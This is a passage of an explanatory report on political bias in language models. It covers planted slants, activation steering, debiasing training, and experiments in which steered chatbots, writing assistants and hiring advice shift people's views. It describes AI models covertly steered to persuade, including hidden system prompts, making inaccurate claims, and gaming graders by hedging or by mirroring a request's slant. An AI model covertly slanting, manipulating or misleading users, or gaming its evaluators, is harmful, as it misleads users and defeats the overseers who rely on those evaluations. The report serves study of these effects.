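The shifts might be much smaller when people ask ordinary questions. The paper's prompt for collecting answers tells the model to reflect "a distinct political ideology" and state its position clearly, so the scores measure which side a model picks when told to pick one. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it might have recognized its own partisan phrases. To check this, the researchers gave the trained models the Political Compass Test, and the results moved in the same directions.

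Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) compared training with prompting in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*. They trained Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3 to express a range of positions from the progressive left to the conservative right, using tasks that included ranking statements and interpreting bills in Congress. Training made the models much better at expressing these positions, while explicit prompts helped only a little. Other studies found much larger effects from persona prompts on bigger models, so training may have a smaller advantage over prompting for those models.

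A planted slant is also harder to find when it spreads between topics. A company that inspected only its training data on economics would find nothing wrong if the slanted examples were about gender. The owl preference that spread through unrelated text is a more extreme case of this problem.

### Shifting a model's internal activity

Someone with full access to a model can also change its slant without retraining it. While a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a *direction*, a pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers that accompanies a change in some property of the text, such as its politics. They can then shift the activations in that direction while the model writes.

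Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three small chat models for statements by 552 American politicians. They looked for directions in the models' internal representations that predicted how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. For politicians left out of the search, the best predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. The same directions also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so the models had not just memorized the politicians' scores.

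To test steering, the researchers generated 1,134 short texts on nine issues while pushing the activations by different amounts. The text generally moved left or right as intended, and its slant correlated with the size of the push at 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and less well on free speech and trust in science. Pushing too hard made the text incoherent. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, whose Political Compass scores moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings tested.

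Tam used a direction of this kind, derived from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, to examine what instruction tuning does. On 84 unfinished sentences, scores spanned a range of 1.75 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for the tuned version. The tuned version also wrote balanced text. It described abortion access as "a complex and sensitive topic" and then listed arguments.

Tam then pushed both versions towards particular kinds of partisan rhetoric. When pushed towards attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. But in an earlier experiment that Tam describes, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction did reverse its stances. Tam concludes that tuning leaves a model's partisan knowledge in place and mostly stops it from affecting what the model writes. If so, the tuned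 model is neutral in ordinary use, but its neutrality could be easy to undo.

The evidence comes from a single small model. Tam found the direction in the tuned version and acknowledges that the base version's scores may therefore not measure partisanship properly. Tam also suggests that earlier studies may have found a left lean only because they forced models to choose between set answers. That may be true of this model's answers to these 84 prompts, but graders found a left lean in other models' open-ended answers to real users' questions.

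The results also show that a score on such a direction is a poor measure of slant by itself. The tuned model's average score was on the Republican side, although its text was balanced. Most of this offset was a constant inherited from the tweets. Much of the rest came from a response to formal writing with numbered points, which happened to be more common among the Republican tweets that triggered the response most strongly. Hu, Yang and colleagues likewise warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix up different concepts.

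### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Political Consistency Training tries to remove covert bias with the same kind of training that can introduce it. Phan and colleagues used it on Qwen3-14B, an open model, in four steps:

1. They took about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and a language model kept the roughly 500 with a clear left–right divide in Western politics.
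2. They made 500 requests to praise or criticize something associated with one side ("Tell me how good..." or "Tell me how bad...") and 500 open requests ("Tell me about...").
3. For each open request, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample answers, one with a covert left slant and one with a covert right slant.
4. Qwen answered the requests, Gemini graded the answers, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely.

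Gemini acted as two separate graders with different instructions. The helpfulness grader gave each answer to the requests for praise or criticism a score from 0 to 5. A score of 0 earned a reward of −4 and a score of 5 earned +2, so the penalty for a refusal was larger than the reward for a full answer.

The sentiment grader scored answers to the open requests. It placed each one on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning sample) to 5 (like the right-leaning one), with 3 as the balanced midpoint. It also rated how much substance the answer had. The reward was the product of the two results:

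| | Strong slant (1) | Slight slant (2) | Balanced (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken answer (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evasive answer (1) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Substantive answer (3) | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The researchers multiplied the two numbers, so a balanced but broken answer scores zero. If they had added them, that answer would have scored 4 points, as much as a substantive answer with a strong slant. A substantive answer with a slight slant also scores higher than a balanced but evasive one, so the model can't do best by saying very little.

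Phan and colleagues combined the two kinds of training, and gave their test two scores, because a model can exploit either one alone. It can raise its sentiment consistency by hedging on everything, or its helpfulness consistency by adopting the slant of each request. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, shows the pattern that hedging produces. In their tests it had the highest sentiment consistency of any Claude model, at 48.6%, and the lowest helpfulness consistency, at 24.4%.

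On the Polarized Contrastive Pairs test, with GPT-5.5 as the grader, the training raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The next best model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Three other graders gave Qwen lower scores for sentiment consistency, between 45.2% and 59.8%, but all ranked it first. On Anthropic's paired requests, which the researchers had not used in training, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and its refusals fell from 4% to 0%. Its policy preferences also moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on the scale with the simulated politicians.

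Companies' own training has not steadily improved these scores. GPT-5 scored 42.6% for sentiment consistency and 86.8% for helpfulness consistency. The later GPT-5.2 scored 35.4% and 50.8%, and GPT-5.5 also scored below GPT-5 on both.

### How the model valued different lives

The training also changed how Qwen answered questions about whose lives matter more. Phan and colleagues had it choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups. From these choices they estimated an exchange rate r, the number of people in one group that the model treats as equivalent to one person in a reference group, so a rate of 1 means equal value. They averaged the absolute value of log₁₀ r over the groups in each category, so that valuing a group at ten times the reference counts the same as valuing it at a tenth.

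The table shows these averages converted back into ratios. A ratio of 10 means the typical group's value was either ten times or one tenth of the reference group's.

| Category | Reference group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White people | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation | Moderates | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion | Atheists | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures | The model itself | 35 | 15 |

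Before the training, Qwen valued every non-white group in the test well below white people. Afterwards the values were much closer, though still far from equal. None of the training requests involved such choices, so something the model learned from writing about political topics must have carried over.

The improved ratios do not show that the trained Qwen would treat real people more fairly, for example when judging loan applications. The ratios come from forced choices about imaginary lives, and bias in those choices can differ from bias in practical decisions. In the experiments on hiring and loans, all the racial effects favoured minorities, although those experiments tested other models.

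### What a model learns from a grader

A model trained this way learns to write answers that a grader scores highly, and those answers may not be fair. The training defines balance as the midpoint between two samples that Gemini wrote. If Gemini's right-leaning samples were milder than its left-leaning ones, the midpoint would be too far left, and Qwen would learn to treat it as balanced.

Phan and colleagues audited the samples and found that Gemini nearly always wrote clearly different left and right versions, whereas 55.4% of GPT-5.5's pairs were hard or impossible to tell apart. They checked whether the samples differed from each other and leaned in the intended direction, but not whether they were equally far from a fair answer. Checking that would require the kind of standard that the method was designed to avoid.

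The midpoint can also be wrong when the evidence favours one side. The graders' instructions list false balance as a form of manipulation, which should help. However, the tests on new kinds of request measured only even-handedness, policy preferences and the valuation of lives, not factual accuracy.

There is good evidence that Qwen learned more than how to get high grades from Gemini. Graders from other companies also preferred its answers, and the improvement carried over to requests written by other researchers. But all the graders were language models, so ratings from Democrats and Republicans would better test whether the answers became fairer or only took on a style that graders rate as fair.

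The requests also contained no information about the user. A model that treats Christianity and Islam alike for an anonymous user can still change its answers for someone who says they are a conservative. Phan and colleagues suggest that the same method could reduce sycophancy if the two samples were an answer that flatters the user's views and one that contradicts them, but they have not tried it.

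## Experiments on conversations with slanted chatbots

To test whether slanted answers change people's minds, researchers have people talk with a chatbot and check whether their opinions shift. Measuring the model's answers alone can't show this. The results depend heavily on whether anyone told the chatbot to take a side.

### How the experiments work

Participants first state their opinion on an issue, often as a number from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to talk with a slanted chatbot or to join a control group, and afterwards everyone states their opinion again. In an invented example, average support for a carbon tax rises from 50 to 56 among people who talk with a chatbot that favours it, and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The chatbot's effect is 4 points, because support would have risen by 2 points without it (perhaps because answering the question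 once made people think about it). Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade than people who don't.

What the control group does also affects the result. If its members have no conversation, the measured effect includes everything the other participants got from chatting, such as basic facts about the issue. If they talk with a neutral chatbot, the difference between the groups is closer to the effect of the slant. Some researchers leave out the opening question. Random assignment still makes the groups similar on average, but the estimate is less precise.

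A *steered* model is instructed or trained to argue a side, while an *unsteered* model answers as it normally would. Experiments with steered models show what a company, government or campaign could do on purpose. Few researchers have run experiments with unsteered models, which are needed to learn whether the usual left lean of chatbots affects people.

### Chatbots with a planted slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. They assigned 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to one of the three versions without telling them it might be biased. Participants had to send at least three messages per task and sent about five on average.

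In the first task, participants learned about two obscure topics on which few people have firm views. One was a topic that liberals usually support (multifamily housing or the Lacey Act, a law on wildlife trade), and the other was one that conservatives usually support (a unilateral foreign policy or covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage). Participants rated each topic on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. The table shows the paper's estimates converted into odds ratios for a more conservative change of opinion, compared with people who talked with the neutral model. A ratio above 1 means the slanted model moved people to the right, and a ratio below 1 means it moved them to the left.

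| Participants | Model | Conservative topic | Liberal topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | 0.43 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Democrats | Conservative | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Republicans | Liberal | 0.45 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Republicans | Conservative | 1.2 (not significant) | 4.1 |

People moved towards the model's side even when it was the other party's side. The conservative model did not move Republicans further on the conservative topic, probably because most of them already supported it. The liberal model had no more effect than the neutral model on the liberal topics because the neutral model had also moved both parties to the left. This slightly weakens the case for treating the neutral model as a neutral control. It had declined to take a position on 76% of the statements in the Political Compass Test, yet its explanations of the liberal topics still made people more favourable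 to them.

In the second task, participants played a mayor who divides money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. The model commented on their first plan, and they discussed it before submitting a final one. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points of the budget and welfare by 2.7, and gave most of that money to veterans. Republicans who talked with the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0 and welfare by 3.4. These are large changes after a short chat, but the money was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by moving it. Also, 48% of participants had asked the model for its opinion, compared with only about 6% on the obscure topics.

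The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative model put more emphasis on security and the liberal model on fairness. Part of the slant was therefore hidden, and only 54% of the people who talked with a slanted model recognized that it was biased.

Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognizing the bias protected people from it, but this part of the analysis is weak. People the model has persuaded have less reason to call it biased, so recognizing bias may be a result of staying unpersuaded as well as a cause. The paper also describes adding recognition to the regression as a control variable. That tests whether people who noticed the bias moved further left or right overall, not whether the slanted model moved them less. The same problem applies to the paper's more hopeful finding, that people who said they knew more about AI were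 less affected. That finding was clear for only one party on one type of topic, so it is weak support for recommending AI education. DiGiuseppe and Robison provide better evidence from an experiment in which randomly assigned warnings about bias made ChatGPT less persuasive.

### Unmodified models and the 2024 election

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested models without instructing them to take a side. The tests took place during the 2024 US presidential campaign, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic candidate. Each of 18 models voted 100 times. Sixteen chose Biden every time, and the other two chose him 74 and 84 times. The models also refused to answer 35.6% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, compared with 16.9% for Trump's.

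Then 695 registered voters discussed the candidates with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, in five exchanges. Before and after, they divided 100 points between Biden and Trump to show which way they leaned. Another 240 voters wrote down their own political views instead of talking with a model. Among the voters who talked with a model, Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump's supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among undecided voters. It stayed at 93.1 among Biden's supporters, many of whom had already given Biden all 100 points.

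Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, which is the paper's headline result. This counts anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as a vote for that candidate, and the shift comes from 36 people. Sixteen undecided voters and five Trump supporters moved to Biden, two undecided voters moved to Trump, and eight Trump supporters and five Biden supporters became undecided. The change in the average is a steadier measure. Compared with people who only wrote down their views, the three models raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

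It isn't clear how much of this was due to slant. GPT-4 leaned towards Biden the least of the three models and had the largest estimated effect, while Llama leaned the most and had the smallest, though the differences could be due to chance. Among undecided voters, though, stronger support for Biden in the model's answers was associated with larger shifts. Open slant put some Trump supporters off. Fifteen of them moved further towards Trump, and one participant complained, "Your AI sounded like a democrat."

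The system prompt used by Potter and colleagues limits what their experiment can show about ordinary use. It required every reply to include the model's "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies and told the model to hide this instruction. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone or to prefer a particular candidate. But assistants normally avoid giving opinions on candidates, so these conversations were partly steered.

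The other problem is the control group. The researchers collected the conversations in mid-May and on 21 June, but most of the control group took part on 6 and 7 June, after Trump's criminal conviction on 30 May, so the date most participants signed up determined which group they were in. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes any difference in how much the groups liked Trump at the start, but it doesn't remove a difference in how ready they were to reconsider.

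### The same models with and without steering

Aldahoul and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the two kinds of influence. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and recruited 1,523 Americans, who each considered one policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, a computer randomly assigned the participant to talk for three minutes with a conservative-leaning model, a liberal-leaning model or a neutral model told to present both sides, or to have no conversation. The participant then supported or opposed the proposal.

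The researchers chose the models by their positions in the earlier voter survey. On gun control, for example, the conservative-leaning models included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal-leaning ones included GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Half of the conditions with a leaning model were steered: a system prompt gently told the model to argue its assigned side. In the unsteered conditions, the same models were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Any difference between the steered and unsteered conditions must therefore come from the instruction rather than the choice of model.

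The table shows the odds of ending up on the conservative side of a proposal, relative to the odds for participants who had a neutral conversation or none.

| Model | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning, unsteered | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Liberal-leaning, unsteered | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.19 |
| Conservative-leaning, steered | 2.16 | 1.74 to 2.67 |
| Liberal-leaning, steered | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

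Only the steered models moved people, and they did so in both directions. The paper's main measure divides the result for one direction by the result for the other, which gives about 3.3 for steered models (2.16 / 0.65) and 0.98 for unsteered ones (0.97 / 0.99). The direct estimate of how much more steered models persuade than unsteered ones is an odds ratio of 3.36 (interval 2.46 to 4.61), or 10.6 percentage points. For unsteered models alone, the odds ratio is 0.98 (interval 0.82 to 1.17), or −0.2 points.

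A simpler count helps to interpret the 10.6 points. Participants ended up on the model's side after 60% of steered conversations and 50% of unsteered ones. Because models argued on both sides, one would expect about 50% if they had no influence. So steering moved about one more person in ten towards the model's side. The gap between people who talked with a steered conservative model and those who talked with a steered liberal one would be roughly twice as large.

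The paper also reports that models persuade people by 3.5 points on average, at least as much as professional campaign advertising does. That average combines steered and unsteered conversations, so it depends on the share of people the researchers assigned to each kind. It does not estimate how much an ordinary chatbot persuades someone who asks it about taxes.

### How much the null result rules out

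A study with too few participants can miss a real effect, so Aldahoul and colleagues decided beforehand on the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, an odds ratio of 1.25 in each direction, or about 1.56 between the two directions (1.25 × 1.25). The upper end of their interval for unsteered models, 1.17, is well below that. They had planned for up to 2,000 participants but stopped after about 1,500 under a preset rule, because continuing had almost no chance of revealing an effect.

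The experiment could have missed a small effect from unsteered chatbots. If odds ratios convert to percentage points as they did for the steered models, an odds ratio of 1.17 corresponds to a shift of about 1.4 points towards the model's side. The advertising studies that the paper uses for comparison found average effects on vote choice of 0.7 to 2.3 points, so an unsteered chatbot could be about as persuasive as some campaign advertisements.

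People who talked with the conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning unsteered models did not end up to the left of people who had a neutral conversation or none. Comparing the two sets of models only with each other could have missed such a shift, because they would look alike if all of them nudged people to the left.

The experiment can't show whether people resisted the unsteered models' slant or hardly encountered any. The models' positions were measured with forced-choice survey questions, and a model that scored well to the left on those may still have given a fairly balanced account of a tax proposal in a three-minute chat.

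Participants moved less when the model argued against their own party, though the researchers had expected steering to work about equally well on people of both parties, whichever side the model argued. This finding held only when steered and unsteered conversations were combined, so it needs repeating. It also seems to conflict with the results of Fisher and colleagues. The topics may explain the difference, since most people know where their party stands on guns but not on the Lacey Act. Trust in AI, familiarity with it, interest in politics and news habits made no reliable difference to how much people moved.

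### Reconciling the two results

Potter and colleagues found that models without an assigned side influenced voters, but Aldahoul and colleagues found that they did not. The most important difference is probably that Potter's team instructed its models to volunteer opinions in every reply, while Aldahoul's told them to behave naturally. A left-leaning model that has to give opinions will argue for the left even if nobody assigns it that side.

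The two studies also measured opinion in different units, so their results can't be compared directly. Someone who moves from 40 to 44 on a 100-point scale has changed measurably but would still give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. An effect as small as the one in *Hidden Persuaders* might be hard to see in the other experiment even if it were real. The models are also up to two years apart, and companies have worked on political even-handedness in that time.

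The later experiment is better evidence on whether a chatbot's ordinary lean changes people's views, because it assigned everyone at random during the same period, fixed its analysis in advance and let the models behave as they normally do. *Hidden Persuaders* is better evidence for the narrower claim that a chatbot which openly shares its opinions can shift a few voters even if its operator has no political aim. That could matter for companies that want their assistants to have more personality.

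### Models told to persuade

The largest experiments tested models whose only task was to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, Grok 3 by 9.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6.

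The researchers varied many features of the conversations to find out what made a model persuasive.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message by it | +3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
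| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from OpenAI's later training. The researchers also trained another model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, and used it to choose among draft replies. This raised the average opinion change produced by a version of Llama with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A group that wanted to spread propaganda would therefore not need one of the largest models or its owner's permission.

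Tailoring had surprisingly little effect, despite widespread worry about it. The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, worked less well than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt can change a conversation in other ways.

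When the chatbots gave more information, it was also less accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the effect reached 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Those conversations contained 22 checkable claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average conversation overall contained fewer than 6, and 16% were inaccurate.

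The false claims seem to be a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. This suggests that a developer could make a persuasive model more truthful without making it less persuasive. It also means that accuracy alone wouldn't protect users from one-sided persuasion.

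In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the US study, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This is much less than the typical effect in the British experiments, probably because people had firmer views of Harris and Trump than of most policy proposals. It is still more than Lin and colleagues say video advertisements usually achieve.

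Facts about policy again worked better than other approaches, here arguments about the candidates' personalities. According to Nature Asia (2025), the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai connect this with imbalances in the models' knowledge. If they are right, a right-wing campaign that used such a model would mislead its audience more often than a left-wing one, without either intending to.

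Nature Asia points out that participants in these election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, the steering was hidden. Participants' views shifted in both cases, so telling users that a chatbot has an agenda would probably not cancel its influence.

Both teams found that part of the effect lasted. A month after talking with GPT-4o, the British participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found, as its title indicates, that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

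### Chatbots that reduce hostility

Steering can also serve aims that most people would support, such as reducing hostility between parties. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had Americans talk for up to ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. In one of their five studies, warmth towards that party rose by 4.3 points out of 100. In another, 67% of participants then chose a real conversation with an opponent over an unpleasant task, compared with 61% of a control group. Most of the added warmth faded within a week. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found that hostility fell when a chatbot played an opponent who agreed with the participant or an ally who disagreed. The allies reduced hostility partly by making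 people cooler towards their own party, and participants' own positions did not change. Nearly all the effects had disappeared after a month. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, compared arguing with a chatbot to writing an essay alone. The chatbot was not better in general, although it seemed to help somewhat when people argued for their own view and the chatbot supplied the other side. Only 58 people wrote essays, so that comparison is imprecise.

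### From a paid survey to everyday use

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. Even so, in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, participants sent no messages in 391 of the assigned conversations. Long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot persuade best, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have them. Their own participants stayed for an average of seven turns when only two were required for payment, but these people had already agreed to take part in a study.

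The researchers also chose the subject. Outside a study, people ask about things they already care about, or come across a political point while getting help with an essay. They can compare the answer with other sources, or choose an assistant whose politics they like. Random assignment removes that choice of assistant, which makes it clear what caused a shift but not how often the same shift would happen in everyday life.

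People who state an opinion, hear an argument and then answer the same question again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for, and some may change their answer by a few points out of politeness. Comparing them with a control group doesn't remove this problem, because people who heard no argument have no such reason to change their answers. The shifts that remained after a month are harder to explain this way, but they are less than half the size of the original ones.

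Most of the experiments measured opinions minutes after a single conversation, and none recorded an actual vote. But people return to the same assistant for months. If a slant's effect is too weak to detect after three minutes, it might fade between conversations, or it might build up as the user encounters similar framings repeatedly. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for weeks while they use a chatbot for their own purposes.

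## Experiments on biased help with writing and decisions

People also use AI for help with tasks such as writing a post or choosing which job applicants to interview. Any bias then comes as part of the help, not as an open argument. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text. Researchers have tested whether slanted suggestions change what people write and believe, and whether biased advice about candidates leads to biased choices.

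### A writing assistant that takes a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word or ignore. Hidden instructions made one group's assistant argue that social media is good for society and the other group's argue that it is bad. The researchers repeated the instruction just before the user's latest sentence because the model otherwise tended to go along with users who argued strongly for the opposite view.

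A separate group of 500 people labelled the sentences. Among participants who wrote unaided, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. According to the paper, participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical one were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression and are presumably odds ratios, which would mean that favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44% and critical ones from 38% to about 55%.

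The writers' own opinions also shifted, but less than their text did. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, against about 0.5 for the text. Few participants could have been trying to please the researchers, because only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

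Most participants did not notice the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Most also did not think the assistant had changed their argument.

### Autocomplete on political issues

Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because few people have firm views about it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, later studied more political questions in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). The total sample was 2,582, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*.

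Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which people wrote short essays, some with an autocomplete tool that researchers had biased toward one side of an issue. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. When one participant began a sentence with "In my view", the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

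Participants then rated their position from 1 to 5. Those who had used the slanted tool moved almost half a point closer to its side than those who had not. About three quarters of the people with AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. This group was self-selected, because users chose whether to accept suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the users who accepted nothing would have been unusually resistant to the view the tool favored, which makes their shift more surprising.

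### Why suggestions might change opinions

Convenience explains part of the change in what people wrote, since accepting a suggestion saves effort. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to +1 (it is good). The assistant shifted posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and still by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and saving effort on a post gives people no reason to change their answer in a later survey.

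Writing a view may also lead people to adopt it. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they do. Someone who has just written that social media brings people together may conclude that they approve of social media. As the theory predicts, the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many of its suggestions. But people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more suggestions, so this pattern is weak evidence for the theory. Views also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, so copying the AI's words isn't necessary for the effect, though the suggestions may still have affected what those people wrote in their own words.

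The suggestions could also have persuaded people by giving them new arguments, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because Dolan reports that autocomplete shifted people's views more than a fixed list did.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a process that fits these results better. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant shifted from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and building on what the AI offered. Even someone who rejects a suggestion spends a few seconds thinking about the AI's point instead of their own. This could explain why people who accepted no suggestions still shifted, and why autocomplete had more influence than a list. It also fits earlier evidence, cited in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), that paragraph-length suggestions influence opinions more than shorter ones, although longer suggestions also contain more arguments. Mor Naaman, the 2026 autocomplete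 study's senior author, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help.

### Why warnings failed here

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, and also tried telling people about the bias afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in attitudes. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people before a conversation with ChatGPT, which made the chatbot 28% less persuasive.

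The kind of influence may explain the difference. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT argued openly, so a suspicious user could discount each argument. A user of autocomplete sees only the end of a sentence they have already started, and may not think of it as an argument. But the warnings also differed: one told people that the model favoured the opposing party, while the other was a general notice about mistakes, without indicating which side they would favour. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to use the same warning in both settings.

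A warning could also change how much people use an assistant without protecting their opinions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people rely less on an AI presented as having values. That should make their text more their own, but it might do less to protect their beliefs, since even people who accepted none of the autocomplete tool's suggestions moved towards the side it favoured.

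### Biased advice about job candidates

Employers often rely on human review to catch bias in hiring software. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations using such software said they don't reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether reviewers correct a racial bias or follow it.

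The researchers had 528 Americans pick three of five candidates to interview for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Four candidates were equally qualified: two white men, and two men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. Names and memberships of student or heritage associations signalled race. Participants had four minutes per job. They made their first choice without advice and then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased AI recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias.

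Anyone who picked three qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often two of the three were white in the AI's recommendations and in people's choices.

| AI's advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
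| Moderately favours white men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favours non-white men | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Recommends only white men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Recommends only non-white men | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People followed the AI in both directions, with only slight resistance when its bias was extreme. Wilson and colleagues write that people "almost exactly replicate" the AI's biases, but the data are not precise enough to support that claim. For low-status jobs, the 12-point difference between no advice and neutral advice was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of that size between people and the AI.

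The 90% figure is easy to misread. It is the share of decisions with a white majority, not the share of white men among the people chosen. Each such decision still included one non-white candidate, so the share of white men was

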